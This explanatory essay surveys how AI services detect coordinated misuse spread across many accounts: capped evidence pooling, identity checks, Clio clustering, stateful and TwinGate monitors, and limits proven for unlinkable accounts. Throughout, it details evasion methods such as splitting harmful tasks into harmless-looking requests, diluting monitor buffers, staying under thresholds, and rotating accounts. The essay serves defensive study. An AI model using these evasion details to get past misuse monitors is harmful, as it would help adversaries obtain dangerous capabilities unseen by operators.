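Tran and colleagues tested SumUp on real social networks, including one of 446,000 YouTube users, and gave the attacker 100 attack edges. SumUp accepted an average of about one false vote per attack edge, even when a tenth of the honest users voted. It kept more than 90% of honest votes as long as fewer than 1% of honest users voted. SumUp can also penalise links that carry votes the collector has identified as false, and eventually remove them. An honest user who has befriended an attacker may lose a link this way, so SumUp slowly restores removed links.

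Customers of an AI service rarely have a network of friends there, but they have payment cards and contracts. An operator could let each card add at most 3 flags to the day's total, however many accounts it pays for. An adversary would then need 53 cards, rather than 53 accounts, to trip the alarm. The amount of protection depends on the price of a card, and Anthropic reports that reseller networks use stolen cards.

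### Two uses of the same group

Once an operator has linked some accounts, it can use the group in two opposite ways. To prevent deliberate false alarms, it should count the whole group as one source and cap it. To detect spreading, it should add up the members' evidence without a cap. For a group $g$ and a cap $c$, the two quantities are

$$\min\Big(c,\ \sum_{i \in g} x_i\Big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i \in g} x_i.$$

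The operator adds the capped sum for each group of linked accounts to the total for the whole service, counting an account without links as a group of one. It also compares each group's uncapped sum with a separate threshold for that group.

Suppose 50 accounts in the running example each produce 3 flags a day. If the operator doesn't link them, they add 150 flags to the capped daily total and raise its average to 1,150. The alarm then fires on about 40% of days, which helps an adversary who wants false alarms. If the operator links the accounts and caps them as one source, together they add only 3 flags a day, and the service-wide alarm almost never fires.

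That cap alone would let a different adversary keep most of its flags out of the total. The same 50 accounts could each produce 9 flags a day, just below the per-source alarm, and the total would include only 3 of their 450 flags. If 500 linked accounts did the same, the total would still include only 3 of their 4,500 flags.

The uncapped sum closes this gap. Fifty ordinary accounts together produce about 5 flags a day. If a group alarm fires at 20 flags in a day, then, again assuming Poisson counts, chance alone would trigger it about once in 40 years across 200 groups of that size. If the 50 accounts produce 3 flags each, the total is 150, over seven times the threshold, and even one flag each would exceed it.

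The operator can run both calculations at once, because they lead to different responses. An adversary who tries to stage an alarm triggers only the group alarm, and reviewers then look at the accounts the adversary used instead of the whole service. The adversary gains little unless those accounts, or some of the accounts linked to them, belong to someone else.

### Wrong groups

If the operator finds only some of the links between accounts, it counts one actor as several. The table shows how many flags a day the 50 accounts can then produce without tripping an alarm. The figures are for the worst case, in which the adversary controls its flags precisely, and do not include daily variation in other accounts' flags.

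| Links the operator has found | Alarm level | Flags a day that escape |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 accounts in one group | 20 for the group | 19 |
| Five separate groups of ten | 10 for each group | 45 |
| None | 10 for each account | 450 |

Partial linkage therefore helps a great deal. Finding five fragments of the coalition reduces the hidden amount by 90%, even though the operator still doesn't know that the fragments belong together.

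The opposite mistake is to group unrelated accounts. Suppose the 50 accounts share a reseller with 950 honest customers, and the operator treats all 1,000 as one group. The group's normal level is 100 flags a day, so a threshold five standard deviations higher would be 150. The honest customers produce 95, which leaves the coalition room for about 55 flags a day instead of 19. A cap of 3 on the whole reseller would discard nearly all of its customers' normal flags. The operator could raise the cap in proportion to the number of customers, but the adversary can inflate that number.

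Merging accounts does the most harm when the operator acts on the whole group. Suspending this reseller would cut off 19 honest accounts for every hostile one. Facebook limited such damage by asking suspicious accounts to pass a test and by cancelling only the actions that matched the rest of the group. Given this risk, a weak link between accounts can justify combining their evidence for a reviewer, but suspending an account because of its group requires a much stronger link.

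Sometimes several actors share one account. Anthropic found that one account, which had been used to write a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox, was relaying requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers. It had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days. Adding up the evidence on that account would treat all those customers as one actor. Some of the accounts that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. To separate actors who share an account or a network, the operator has to look at the requests themselves.

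Stolen credentials also mix different actors under one account, and this case is worse because all the evidence points to the victim. In one series of break-ins, an attacker used a stolen API key, the password that lets a customer's software reach the model, for about three weeks against other organisations. Suspending the account stops the attacker, but the operator should not conclude that the customer is hostile or penalise everyone linked to that customer.

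### Identity checks and privacy

Identity checks raise the price of an account. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from countries it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that don't provide it. According to Uren, resellers respond with forged documents, and when those fail, they send agents to low-income countries to recruit people to complete the check in person. The checks evidently haven't made reselling unprofitable, since customers still pay 70 to 90% less than the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they exploit free trial credits and sell records of the conversations.

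They also don't stop an adversary who takes over genuine accounts. Facebook's staff examined how attackers had obtained the accounts that SynchroTrap caught installing rogue apps. About 29% were fake, 43% had been taken over using malicious software, and 21% had been taken over by tricking their owners. Nearly two thirds therefore belonged to real people, most of whom could presumably have proved who they were.

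Banning single accounts achieves little when new identities are easy to get. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days and was using subscriptions registered to new identities within weeks. After Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts before it acts, so that it can remove the whole network at once.

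These measures also burden honest customers. A universal identity check requires documents from everyone and excludes people who have none or who have good reasons not to reveal their names. Checking only the members of suspicious groups spares most honest customers, but the operator can find those groups only if it keeps records of payments, addresses and devices for all customers. Anthropic traced the accounts it attributes to DeepSeek to specific researchers, and matched those it attributes to Moonshot to the public profiles of senior staff. The same methods could expose a journalist or a dissident who keeps a second account for safety.

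An operator can reduce the risk by storing identifiers in scrambled form, which still shows that two accounts share a card without revealing the card number. It can also delete the records after a fixed time, but it then loses the links between accounts that were active months apart. Some customers use services that retain no content. The virology platform used such a service to hide what its users asked. Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biology will require both some retention of data and some verification of who is asking. If an operator keeps neither content nor identifiers, there are proven limits on what any monitor can detect.

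## AI misuse monitors that pool evidence across accounts

The alarms in the running example count flags, so they work only if the classifier flags at least some of a coalition's requests. An adversary can evade the classifier by splitting a harmful task into requests that each look ordinary. The coalition then produces no more flags than honest accounts do, so no way of adding up flags will reveal it. Detecting such a task requires what researchers call a stateful monitor, which keeps the requests, or a compact record of them, and judges them together.

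### Why one conversation is not enough

A standard monitor scores each conversation using only its contents. Suppose a harmful task requires ten pieces of information, and honest customers ask for each of the ten every day. Any threshold low enough to flag an adversary's ten conversations would flag the honest ones too. A better classifier wouldn't help, because the requests are harmful only when one actor receives all ten answers.

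*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites a real espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which the attackers split their intrusions into many requests that were each plausible alone. Anthropic stopped the campaign partly by identifying and banning the accounts involved.

To measure how well the method works, Brown and colleagues generated several thousand multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and kept 50 that weak models without safeguards usually got wrong and safety-trained models refused. GPT-5 answered correctly about 1% of the time when asked these questions directly. When a weak model split each question into harmless-looking ones, sent those to GPT-5 and combined the replies, it answered about half of the original questions correctly.

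They then tested whether Llama Guard, a model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, could recognise the divided questions. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Llama Guard scored 0.71 on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into answering a forbidden question, and 0.60 on divided questions. After training on examples of these attacks, it reached 0.89 on jailbreaks but only 0.76 on divided questions.

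### A buffer for each user

A monitor can do better by judging users instead of single prompts. Brown and colleagues assumed that the provider can trace all of a user's queries to one account. They started with a rolling window, where a language model reads the user's most recent queries. They limited the window to about 30 queries, reasoning that a realistic monitor can read only a limited amount of text at once. This worked well when a large share of the queries were harmful, but a user can push harmful queries out of the window by mixing in enough harmless ones.

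Their alternative is a buffer that holds the most suspicious prompts from the user's whole history, 30 at most. Whenever the user sends a query, a language model reads the buffer, starting with the most suspicious prompt, and labels the user harmful or benign. The provider denies further requests from users labeled harmful. A harmless query can now displace a harmful one only if it scores as more suspicious.

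A rough calculation shows how much the buffer helps. An AUC of 0.76 is what we would get if harmful and harmless prompts had normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and means 1 apart. For a user who has sent 400 prompts, the average numbers would be:

| Harmful prompts among the 400 | Harmful prompts in a window of 30 | Harmful prompts in a buffer of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 11 |
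| 4 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The buffer contains about four times as many harmful prompts as the window, but most of its prompts are still harmless. In the tests, judging the buffer instead of single prompts raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 for the tuned Llama Guard and from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model that is better at reasoning about a list of prompts.

Dilution remains a weakness. Brown and colleagues found that it could still greatly increase false positives for every classifier they tried. With the threshold set to catch 90% of harmful users, only 13 to 19% of the flags were correct. (The paper's table labels the remaining 81 to 87% a false positive rate, but this is the share of flags that were wrong.)

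Even this result may be too favourable. The share of flags that were correct was nearly the same whether 1 in 10 or 1 in 4,000 of a harmful user's prompts were harmful. At the lower rate, a user with 400 prompts has less than a 10% chance of having sent any harmful prompt. If users in this test had no more than 400 prompts each, the monitor would have had to flag nearly everyone to catch 90% of the harmful users.

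A buffer also depends on harmful fragments looking at least slightly suspicious. *Magnet* (2026) proposes tracking what a user has become able to do over many sessions, however suspicious each request looks. It warns against compressing a user's history along a single dimension, because noisy content can then crowd out the relevant signal.

Both methods track individual users, so an adversary can escape them by changing accounts. Brown and colleagues reply that new accounts cost money and that frequent switching may itself look unusual. But Anthropic has found networks of thousands of accounts, which suggests that some adversaries can easily afford new ones.

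### Clio and its minimum group size

Anthropic's Clio system looks for patterns across accounts. Claude summarises each conversation in a sample, and an embedding model turns each summary into a vector (a list of numbers) so that summaries with similar meanings have similar vectors. Clio then groups the vectors into clusters, and Claude describes each cluster.

*Clio* reports that the system found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. The system also found a network of accounts that used one elaborate prompt to produce explicit role-play, and several accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts because they appear in a cluster, since some of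 their owners might be innocent.

To protect privacy, Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. If the minimum were 100 accounts, for example, a coalition of 50 would not show up in the results however active it was. Anthropic applies these minimums when it uses Clio for research but not in safety investigations, where a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. The safety team may therefore still see a small coalition that is hidden from researchers. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes sharing cluster descriptions with outside researchers under the system's new name, Anthropic Insights. After privacy testers identified a popular open-source project from one description, Anthropic planned to raise the minimums substantially, which would hide larger groups too.

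Small coalitions can escape even a safety investigation, because the operator sets the number of clusters before the algorithm divides the sample. In the paper's cost estimate, 100,000 conversations form 1,000 clusters, averaging 100 each. A coalition with 20 conversations in the sample would probably end up inside a larger cluster of innocent conversations. Sampling also shrinks coalitions, since a 1% sample would contain only about two conversations from a coalition that had 200. Anthropic keeps the real number of clusters secret because it would reveal how much coordinated activity can go unnoticed.

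It is unknown how much coordinated misuse Clio misses. The published tests measure its accuracy at sorting artificial conversations by topic, which was 94% for ordinary topics and 84% for worrying ones. According to the Clio paper, the system is not useful for finding rare but very harmful behaviour.

### Clustering live traffic

Clio examines conversations after they have taken place, when the adversary may already have finished. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that can refuse a request while an attack is in progress. It works on contexts, meaning a user's current request together with the conversation so far. For each new request, the monitor goes through these steps:

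1. A standard monitor reads the context and gives it a suspicion score $s$ between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the context into a vector.
3. The system compares this vector with the centre of each existing cluster and assigns the context to the closest one. If even the closest is too different, the context starts a new cluster.
4. The cluster stores the context and its score in a buffer, unless the buffer already contains an exact copy.
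5. The system checks whether the new score, or the evidence in the buffer, is high enough to justify a closer look.
6. If so, a language model acting as a judge reads the new context alongside the most suspicious earlier ones in the cluster, and allows or refuses the request. Otherwise the request goes ahead.

The check in step 5 can be written as a formula. Let $s_{(1)} \ge s_{(2)} \ge \dots$ be the scores of the earlier contexts in the buffer, from highest to lowest. The system calls the judge if

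$$s > h \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Big(s_{(1)} + \dots + s_{(k)} > b \ \text{ and }\ s_{(k)} > a\Big).$$

The first condition covers a request that is very suspicious by itself. The second requires the $k$ highest scores to add up to more than $b$ and each to be above $a$. Brown and colleagues tuned the thresholds on separate data.

The monitor stays fast because it compares each request only with cluster centres, which are far fewer than the $N$ earlier contexts. Regrouping all the contexts for each request would take time proportional to $N^2$, and searching through them would take time proportional to $N$. For about 99% of requests, the response time stayed close to that of the standard monitor. The delay mainly affects the few requests that go to the judge.

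### Limits on contexts but not on accounts

Several steps limit the influence of one noisy context. Its score cannot exceed 1, and exact copies of it add nothing. The cluster's evidence can trigger a review only if at least $k$ earlier contexts score above $a$. One context can still trigger a review through the first condition, but that condition works like a per-source alarm because it depends only on the new request's own score.

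No step in the published algorithm limits one account's influence. The buffer and the sum both count contexts, and an account can produce any number of them. The judge's instructions treat repetition within one session as weaker evidence than similar activity in several sessions. But each piece of evidence is labeled only with a session number, and one customer can open many sessions.

Suppose, for illustration, that $k = 5$, $a = 0.3$ and $b = 2.5$. If a broken script sends the same request 500 times, each time in a new session, the buffer stores it only once. But if the script adds the current time to each request, the copies differ, and five of them with scores of 0.6 are enough to call the judge. The judge would probably recognise the requests as harmless, so the direct harm is some delay and wasted computing time. The greater risk is that the script's requests fill all $k$ places and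 keep evidence from other accounts away from the judge. Allowing each account only one of the $k$ places would prevent this, and triggering a review through the cluster would then take at least five accounts.

Because $k$ contexts must score above $a$, contexts that score below $a$ cannot trigger a review by themselves, however many there are. A thousand related contexts with scores of 0.29 would never trigger one, whereas five with scores of 0.6 would. The sum also does not grow with the size of a campaign, because it includes only the top $k$ scores.

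Using only the top scores makes sense because the sum of all scores in a busy cluster would eventually exceed any fixed threshold, even if every user were honest. But the top scores also rise with traffic. If 1% of honest contexts score above 0.5, a cluster of 50 honest contexts contains such a score at most about half the time, while a cluster of 1,000 contains about ten. Every new request in the larger cluster would then go to the judge, even without any misuse. The operator can raise the thresholds as traffic grows, but this lets an adversary do more without exceeding them.

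### Tests on simulated traffic

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues built a system that splits security-competition tasks among many AI agents. A weak model that could solve none of ten hard tasks alone solved about 37% of them by directing agents based on a stronger model, without giving any agent the whole task. At modest false positive rates, a standard monitor caught almost all attacks that were split up within a single conversation, but only about a fifth of those spread across separate conversations.

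They then inserted 50 such campaigns into harmless traffic from existing records of coding agents and web assistants, and repeated the test five times with different harmless conversations. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused a request.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positive rate |
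|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the stateful monitor caught about five more campaigns out of 50 than the standard one, a useful but modest improvement.

The last two rows need some caution because a sentence in the paper's description of them breaks off in the middle. It most likely means that the standard monitor needs more than twice as many false positives to catch 85% of campaigns. The same passage compares the stateful monitor with a standard one that caught 68.3%, but doesn't clearly state the standard monitor's false positive rate.

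The claim that the stateful monitor catches attacks about 30% earlier is also based on that passage. The number of harmful steps before detection fell from 37.2 to 25.4 on the paper's measure of delay, which focuses on the slowest detections. But Brown and colleagues counted a missed campaign as if the monitor had detected it at its last step, so part of the improvement probably comes from missing fewer campaigns rather than catching the same ones sooner.

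Timing is a problem for other monitors too. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors that judge an agent's actions on divided tasks. The first flag fell within the harmful part of the activity in only 33 to 50% of harmful cases.

The false positive rates are high for a monitor that refuses requests. At a rate of 1.47%, it would refuse something in 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. This rate is about 30 times the 0.05% of real traffic that the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Brown and colleagues deliberately used a strict policy that forbids even competition exercises. They warn in their instructions to the judge that the policy may block legitimate defensive work.

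We cannot tell from simulated traffic how the monitor would perform when misuse is much rarer. If 1 in 10,000 conversations were harmful, the background would be 100 times larger than the largest one tested, and the monitor's advantage had already narrowed as the background grew. We can also learn little from the records about professional security testers, whose work looks most like the attacks. A simulation built from separate harmless conversations also leaves out much of what makes real accounts resemble each other, such as shared software, resellers and broken scripts.

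The simulation may also have made the attacks too easy to group. All the harmful conversations came from one attack system, while the harmless ones came from other tools and models, so the embedding model could have matched the attacks partly by their style or format. A real coalition could use several tools, and honest customers could use the same ones.

### Two months of attacks

Brown and colleagues also had six people attack successive versions of the monitor for two months. The testers knew exactly how it worked and could see its scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names.

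The exercise revealed two main failures. First, changes in wording could scatter one campaign's evidence over several neighbouring clusters and so delay a review. Brown and colleagues then matched each request to a set of related clusters instead of one. Second, ambiguous examples stayed in the memory too long and caused many false positives. To reduce these, the final version removes duplicates and shows the judge only the most suspicious contexts.

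The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it was not designed to do. People who try to get around a safeguard tend to reuse variants of the same prompt, even when they change accounts, so the evidence accumulates in one cluster. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, whereas within a single conversation the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off.

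The monitor caught testers in 82% of 644 sessions in which they tried to mislead the judge through the text it was reading. This is encouraging, but the misses matter because the judge makes the final decision. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary who works hard to disguise each task can still hide evidence and complete part of an attack.

### TwinGate and monitoring without account data

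*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor for services that cannot reliably tell who sent a request. The monitor uses two embedding models to compare each request with all stored earlier requests, regardless of sender. One model represents the literal meaning of the text. The other has learned to give similar vectors to requests that serve the same harmful goal, even if their subjects look unrelated.

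TwinGate first checks whether a new request means almost the same as an earlier one. If so, it repeats its earlier decision, which keeps common harmless questions from looking like a coordinated campaign. Otherwise, it uses the second model to find the earlier request with the most similar goal, and blocks the new request if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

The training method pulls together the fragments of each harmful task and pushes harmless requests away from them, but does not pull harmless requests towards each other. When Sun and colleagues trained a version that also grouped harmless requests, its performance collapsed. They used the same models to split both harmful and harmless tasks into fragments so that TwinGate could not tell them apart by writing style, which avoids one of the problems with the other simulation.

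TwinGate blocked at least one fragment of more than 76% of the harmful goals in tests where those goals were not in the training data, while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. The rate for harmless requests is per request, so we cannot compare it directly with a rate per conversation. At 0.2%, a user who sends 100 harmless requests has about an 18% chance of at least one wrong refusal, if the errors are independent.

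One earlier match is enough for TwinGate to block a request, whereas the cluster rule in the other monitor requires $k$ suspicious contexts before it even calls the judge. Sun and colleagues tested stricter versions on a subset of the data, with false positives still below 0.2%:

| Earlier matches required | Harmful goals detected | Average position of the first blocked fragment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
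| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

Requiring more matches would protect better against a single misleading request, but a harmful task may be split into only a few requests. With three required matches, the adversary receives about three answers before the first refusal, and TwinGate misses almost half of the harmful goals.

TwinGate cannot cap an account's influence because it has no account data. Instead, its high similarity threshold limits the effect of a noisy request, since a stored request affects only others very close to it. Sun and colleagues tested this by giving an attacker full knowledge of the system and of the harmless requests that users were about to send. The attacker filled the memory with altered copies designed to get the harmless requests blocked, but the false positive rate stayed at about 0.2%. The alterations that made the copies look malicious also moved them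 too far from the harmless requests to affect them. This is strong evidence that this particular attack fails, though a flood of genuinely suspicious requests on a topic that honest users also ask about might have a different effect.

TwinGate was also effective against attackers who tried to avoid detection. One automated attack succeeded 99% of the time without a defence, about 9% of the time against TwinGate, and 18% of the time when the attacker had full access to TwinGate's internal workings. Failed attempts helped the defence because TwinGate stored them and could match later attempts to them.

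Memory is a harder limit, because one graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory can hold only about six million requests. At 1,000 requests a second, it fills up in 100 minutes, so a patient adversary could wait that long between fragments. To keep evidence for longer, TwinGate merges similar old requests, and its accuracy remained high with one entry in memory for every four requests. At that ratio, a month of traffic at 1,000 requests a second would still require about 108 such processors for each of the system's two databases. Larger databases can store more, but keeping records for months increases the risk to privacy.

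Even with unlimited memory, TwinGate could not distinguish one adversary's matching requests from those of several unrelated people interested in the same subject. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines this ambiguity by keeping the visible requests fixed and changing who shares the answers.

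## What no monitor can do when accounts cannot be linked

Suppose three accounts at an AI service each ask for a small piece of program code. Honest customers ask for all three pieces, and each piece is harmless alone, but together they make a hacking tool. Whether anybody is building that tool depends on where the answers go after they leave the service. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, which appeared in August 2026, Sun, Zhao and colleagues work out how much protection a monitor can give when it doesn't know this. (Sun also led the work on TwinGate.)

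In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), Glukhov and colleagues analysed the harm that can come from combining individually safe answers. Their defence limits what an adversary can learn from $k$ exchanges with a model. This guarantee is hard to use if the service can't tell which exchanges were with the same person.

### Two worlds with the same requests

In the model, the service sees every request and knows which requests come from the same account or from accounts it can link. It must allow or block each request before answering. It does not see who combines the answers afterwards, and an adversary can send each request from a new account that the service cannot link to the others. The model otherwise favours the service, which has unlimited memory and computing power and knows exactly what functionality each request would provide.

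The three accounts could belong to one adversary who combines the answers, or to three unrelated programmers who each need one piece. The text, accounts and timing are the same in both cases, so any monitor makes the same decisions in both. If it allows all three requests, the adversary gets the tool in the first case, and if it blocks one, it turns away an honest programmer in the second.

A better classifier doesn't help, because it computes its scores from the same requests and therefore gives the same scores in both worlds. Sun, Zhao and colleagues prove that this also holds for embeddings, summaries, draft answers and the model's internal activations, and even for a monitor that retrains itself on the traffic. All of these may improve the service's understanding of what a request provides, but the ideal defender already has that information. (Filtering the answers could still make the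 tool harder to build, at the cost of giving the honest programmers worse answers too.)

*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) contains a similar result. Its method scores each account by adding up the evidence of manipulation that the account was exposed to. If two groups of accounts have the same distribution of exposure, their scores have the same distribution, and the method can't separate them.

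### The price of protection

The service can still stop attacks if it is willing to block honest requests too. Suppose $c$ honest customers request the same operation (piece of functionality) as the adversary. If nothing distinguishes the $c+1$ requests, a rule that blocks the adversary's request with probability $r$ also blocks an average of $cr$ honest ones. The adversary needs every operation in a task, so the service only has to block one, ideally the one that the fewest honest customers want.

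Let $D$ be the number of honest requests for the least requested operation of each task, added up over all the tasks that the service wants to protect. Let $B$ be the average number of honest requests that the service blocks. If the adversary gets one attempt at each operation, the lowest success rate that any monitor can achieve is

$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right).$$

A monitor reaches this limit by making one random choice for the whole campaign. With probability $B/D$ it blocks every request for the chosen operations, and otherwise it blocks nothing. Separate random choices for each task would protect each task just as well, but would give the adversary a better chance of completing at least one.

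The paper's balanced example has 91 tasks with 365 operations in total, and one honest request for each operation. $D$ is 91, so stopping every attack requires blocking 91 of the 365 honest requests, or 24.93%. If the service blocks only 1% of them, or 3.65 on average, the adversary succeeds about 96% of the time. The tasks have four operations on average, so each percentage point of honest requests blocked lowers the success rate by about four points.

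More honest traffic doesn't improve this tradeoff. If the honest requests for every operation double, $D$ also doubles, and stopping every attack still means losing 24.93% of honest requests.

Repeated attempts make protection more expensive. To withhold an operation, the service must refuse all $R$ attempts, and honest customers try again after a refusal too. Let $\beta$ be the share of honest requests that the service blocks, including these repeats, and let $d$ be the share of honest customers who want one of the chosen operations. The limit becomes

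$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\beta}{d\,\big(R-(R-1)\beta\big)}\right).$$

In the balanced example $d$ is 91/365. With two attempts and 1% of honest requests blocked, the adversary succeeds about 98% of the time.

This increase depends on how the operator counts the harm. The operator counts a customer who is refused twice as two blocked requests. If the operator instead requires that at most 1% of customers never get an answer, the lowest achievable success rate stays at 96% however many attempts people make.

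### Regular customers and newcomers

These formulas assume that the adversary's accounts look the same as honest customers' accounts. At the opposite extreme, all the honest requests for an operation come from one established group of accounts, and only the adversary uses new accounts. The service can then choose one operation per task and block the first request for it from any unfamiliar group.

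Sun, Zhao and colleagues used 91 tasks and 11,393 honest requests to calculate how many honest requests the rule would have to block to stop every single-attempt attack. It would have to block 91 of them (0.80%) when the honest groups were established and recognisable, and 17.54% when every honest customer also arrived through a new account. They also sorted the honest requests into random groups in 800 different ways and let the rule block 1% of the honest requests. The median success rate was 80%, and nine tenths of the results were between 36% and 91%.

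Even at the favourable extreme, repeated attempts help the adversary. When the service blocks 1% of honest requests, the adversary succeeds 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. The service also doesn't learn from its refusals, since a refusal doesn't show whether it stopped an adversary or an honest newcomer.

The easy defence therefore works, but it disadvantages newcomers. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) found the same burden in a game where strangers meet in pairs, choose whether to cooperate and can change their names freely. If a few players are malicious or make occasional mistakes, no stable pattern of play achieves much more cooperation than one in which newcomers accept bad treatment until they have earned a reputation.

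At an AI service, the burden of blocking new accounts depends on how many honest customers are new. In the main data set, blocking the chosen operations for everyone would stop 17.54% of honest requests. Blocking them just for new accounts would keep that share within 1% only if those accounts sent fewer than about 6% of the honest requests for these operations.

### Ten policies and 91 tasks

To test real monitors, Sun, Zhao and colleagues generated programming tasks with a harmful overall purpose. They kept a task only if commercial models refused it as a whole, a weaker model without safeguards couldn't complete it alone, and the separately requested pieces worked together. Of the 491 tasks, 262 passed. The main data set contains the 91 that also had at least ten honest requests for every operation. They ran code to check that the answers to the honest requests provided the same functionality.

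They then replayed the same stream of requests many times, changing which of the matching requests belonged to the adversary, so a monitor could not succeed just by recognising how the adversary's requests were worded. A monitor counted as usable only if it blocked at most 1% of the matching honest requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated ones.

The ten policies included a baseline with no defence, versions of TwinGate and of the clustering monitor built by Brown and colleagues, and an exact ledger. The ledger recorded which operation each request provided, and blocked any request that would complete a task when requests from all accounts were combined. The table gives results for one attempt, first on task types like those used to develop the monitors and then on new types. "Blocked" is the share of matching honest requests that each policy blocked.

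| Policy | Attack success | Blocked | Attack success, new types | Blocked, new types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word-pattern classifier | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a safety classifier | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Judge with a running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
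| Judge with descriptions of the tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Judge with a record of capabilities | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching to known operations | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Exact ledger | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

No policy was effective within the limits. Some of the failures were due to poor calibration, because the thresholds came from separate tasks. But even when Sun, Zhao and colleagues chose thresholds with hindsight on the new task types, the adversary's lowest success rate was 96% with 1% of requests blocked and 60% with 10% blocked. Across 1,381 threshold settings, the monitors blocked the adversary's requests a median of 1.03 times as often as the matching honest ones, so they could hardly tell them apart.

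The exact ledger interpreted every request perfectly. When it kept a separate record for each group of linked accounts, it blocked no honest requests, but every attack that used new accounts succeeded. A reference monitor that also had a record of who shared the answers stopped every attack and blocked no honest requests, entirely because it could link the accounts that belonged together.

The experiment is a weaker test of the other monitors. The judges were small language models that read only the first 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the honest requests began with a long background passage, so the judges never reached the part that asked for something. When that passage was removed, the scores still didn't separate hostile requests from honest ones. But the clustering monitor's judge then gave almost every request the same score, which suggests that it was too weak to test the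 method. The version of TwinGate in the experiment read less than 5% of a typical request, and a repaired version still blocked nothing.

The results also depend on how many honest customers want the same things as the adversary. With only one honest request for each hostile one, the judge with a running summary held the adversary's success rate on the new task types to about 40%, apparently within both limits. With five attempts, the rate rose to 84%.

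An operator could reasonably object to the 1% limit, which applies only to honest requests for the protected operations. In one replay, these made up 0.061% of honest traffic, so blocking a quarter of them would affect about 0.016% of all honest requests. That is about a third of the refusal rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. However, the refusals would all fall on one small group, which presumably includes many security professionals. Also, no real operator has an exact ledger.

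### How closely real traffic fits the model

The most questionable assumption is that hostile requests look just like honest ones. Khilar (2026) tested this in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* by adding simulated campaigns to real chatbot conversations. In each campaign, 50 accounts collected answers to train a copy of the model. The monitor could not link accounts and checked whether a group of them was sending unusually similar requests.

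Khilar's theory includes a simple form of the indistinguishability argument. Suppose that an honest group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a fraction $\pi$ of weeks, and that the monitor may give a false alarm in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of weeks. It can then detect the campaign in at most a fraction

$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

of the weeks in which it is active. If the false alarm limit is 1% and such an honest group appears in 5% of weeks, the monitor misses the campaign at least 80% of the time.

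In practice, simple campaigns were much more distinctive than that. On 17 weeks of data that Khilar had set aside, three detectors caught campaigns built from a standard set of mathematics questions in 86 to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that checked one account at a time had caught almost none in earlier tests. Real adversaries can be careless too, and Khilar notes that Anthropic linked the accounts in the largest campaign it has reported because they all used one fixed prompt.

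But the detectors also raised the alarm in 87 to 100% of weeks when ten honest accounts ran a standard mathematics test on the model, as a customer might before buying. They responded to a coordinated change of topic, which can be innocent. The campaigns were also unrealistically large, at 14 to 50% of the accounts observed. Khilar found no usable detector for campaigns of 2.5% or less, and the running example's coalition of 50 accounts is only 0.5% of its service.

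When simulated adversaries blended in well enough to escape every detector, their campaigns improved the copied model at most 42% as much as a detectable campaign did. This result comes from one small model and one mathematics test. A reseller might avoid this loss by forwarding real customers' requests, but Khilar did not simulate that case.

These findings help explain why the clustering monitor worked in its original tests but blocked nothing here. In Brown and colleagues' simulated traffic, few honest users asked for the same things as the attackers, so the subject of a request helped to tell them apart. Sun and colleagues likewise tested TwinGate with harmless requests that they had not matched to the harmful ones by functionality. Both monitors could therefore use differences that the later experiment deliberately removed.

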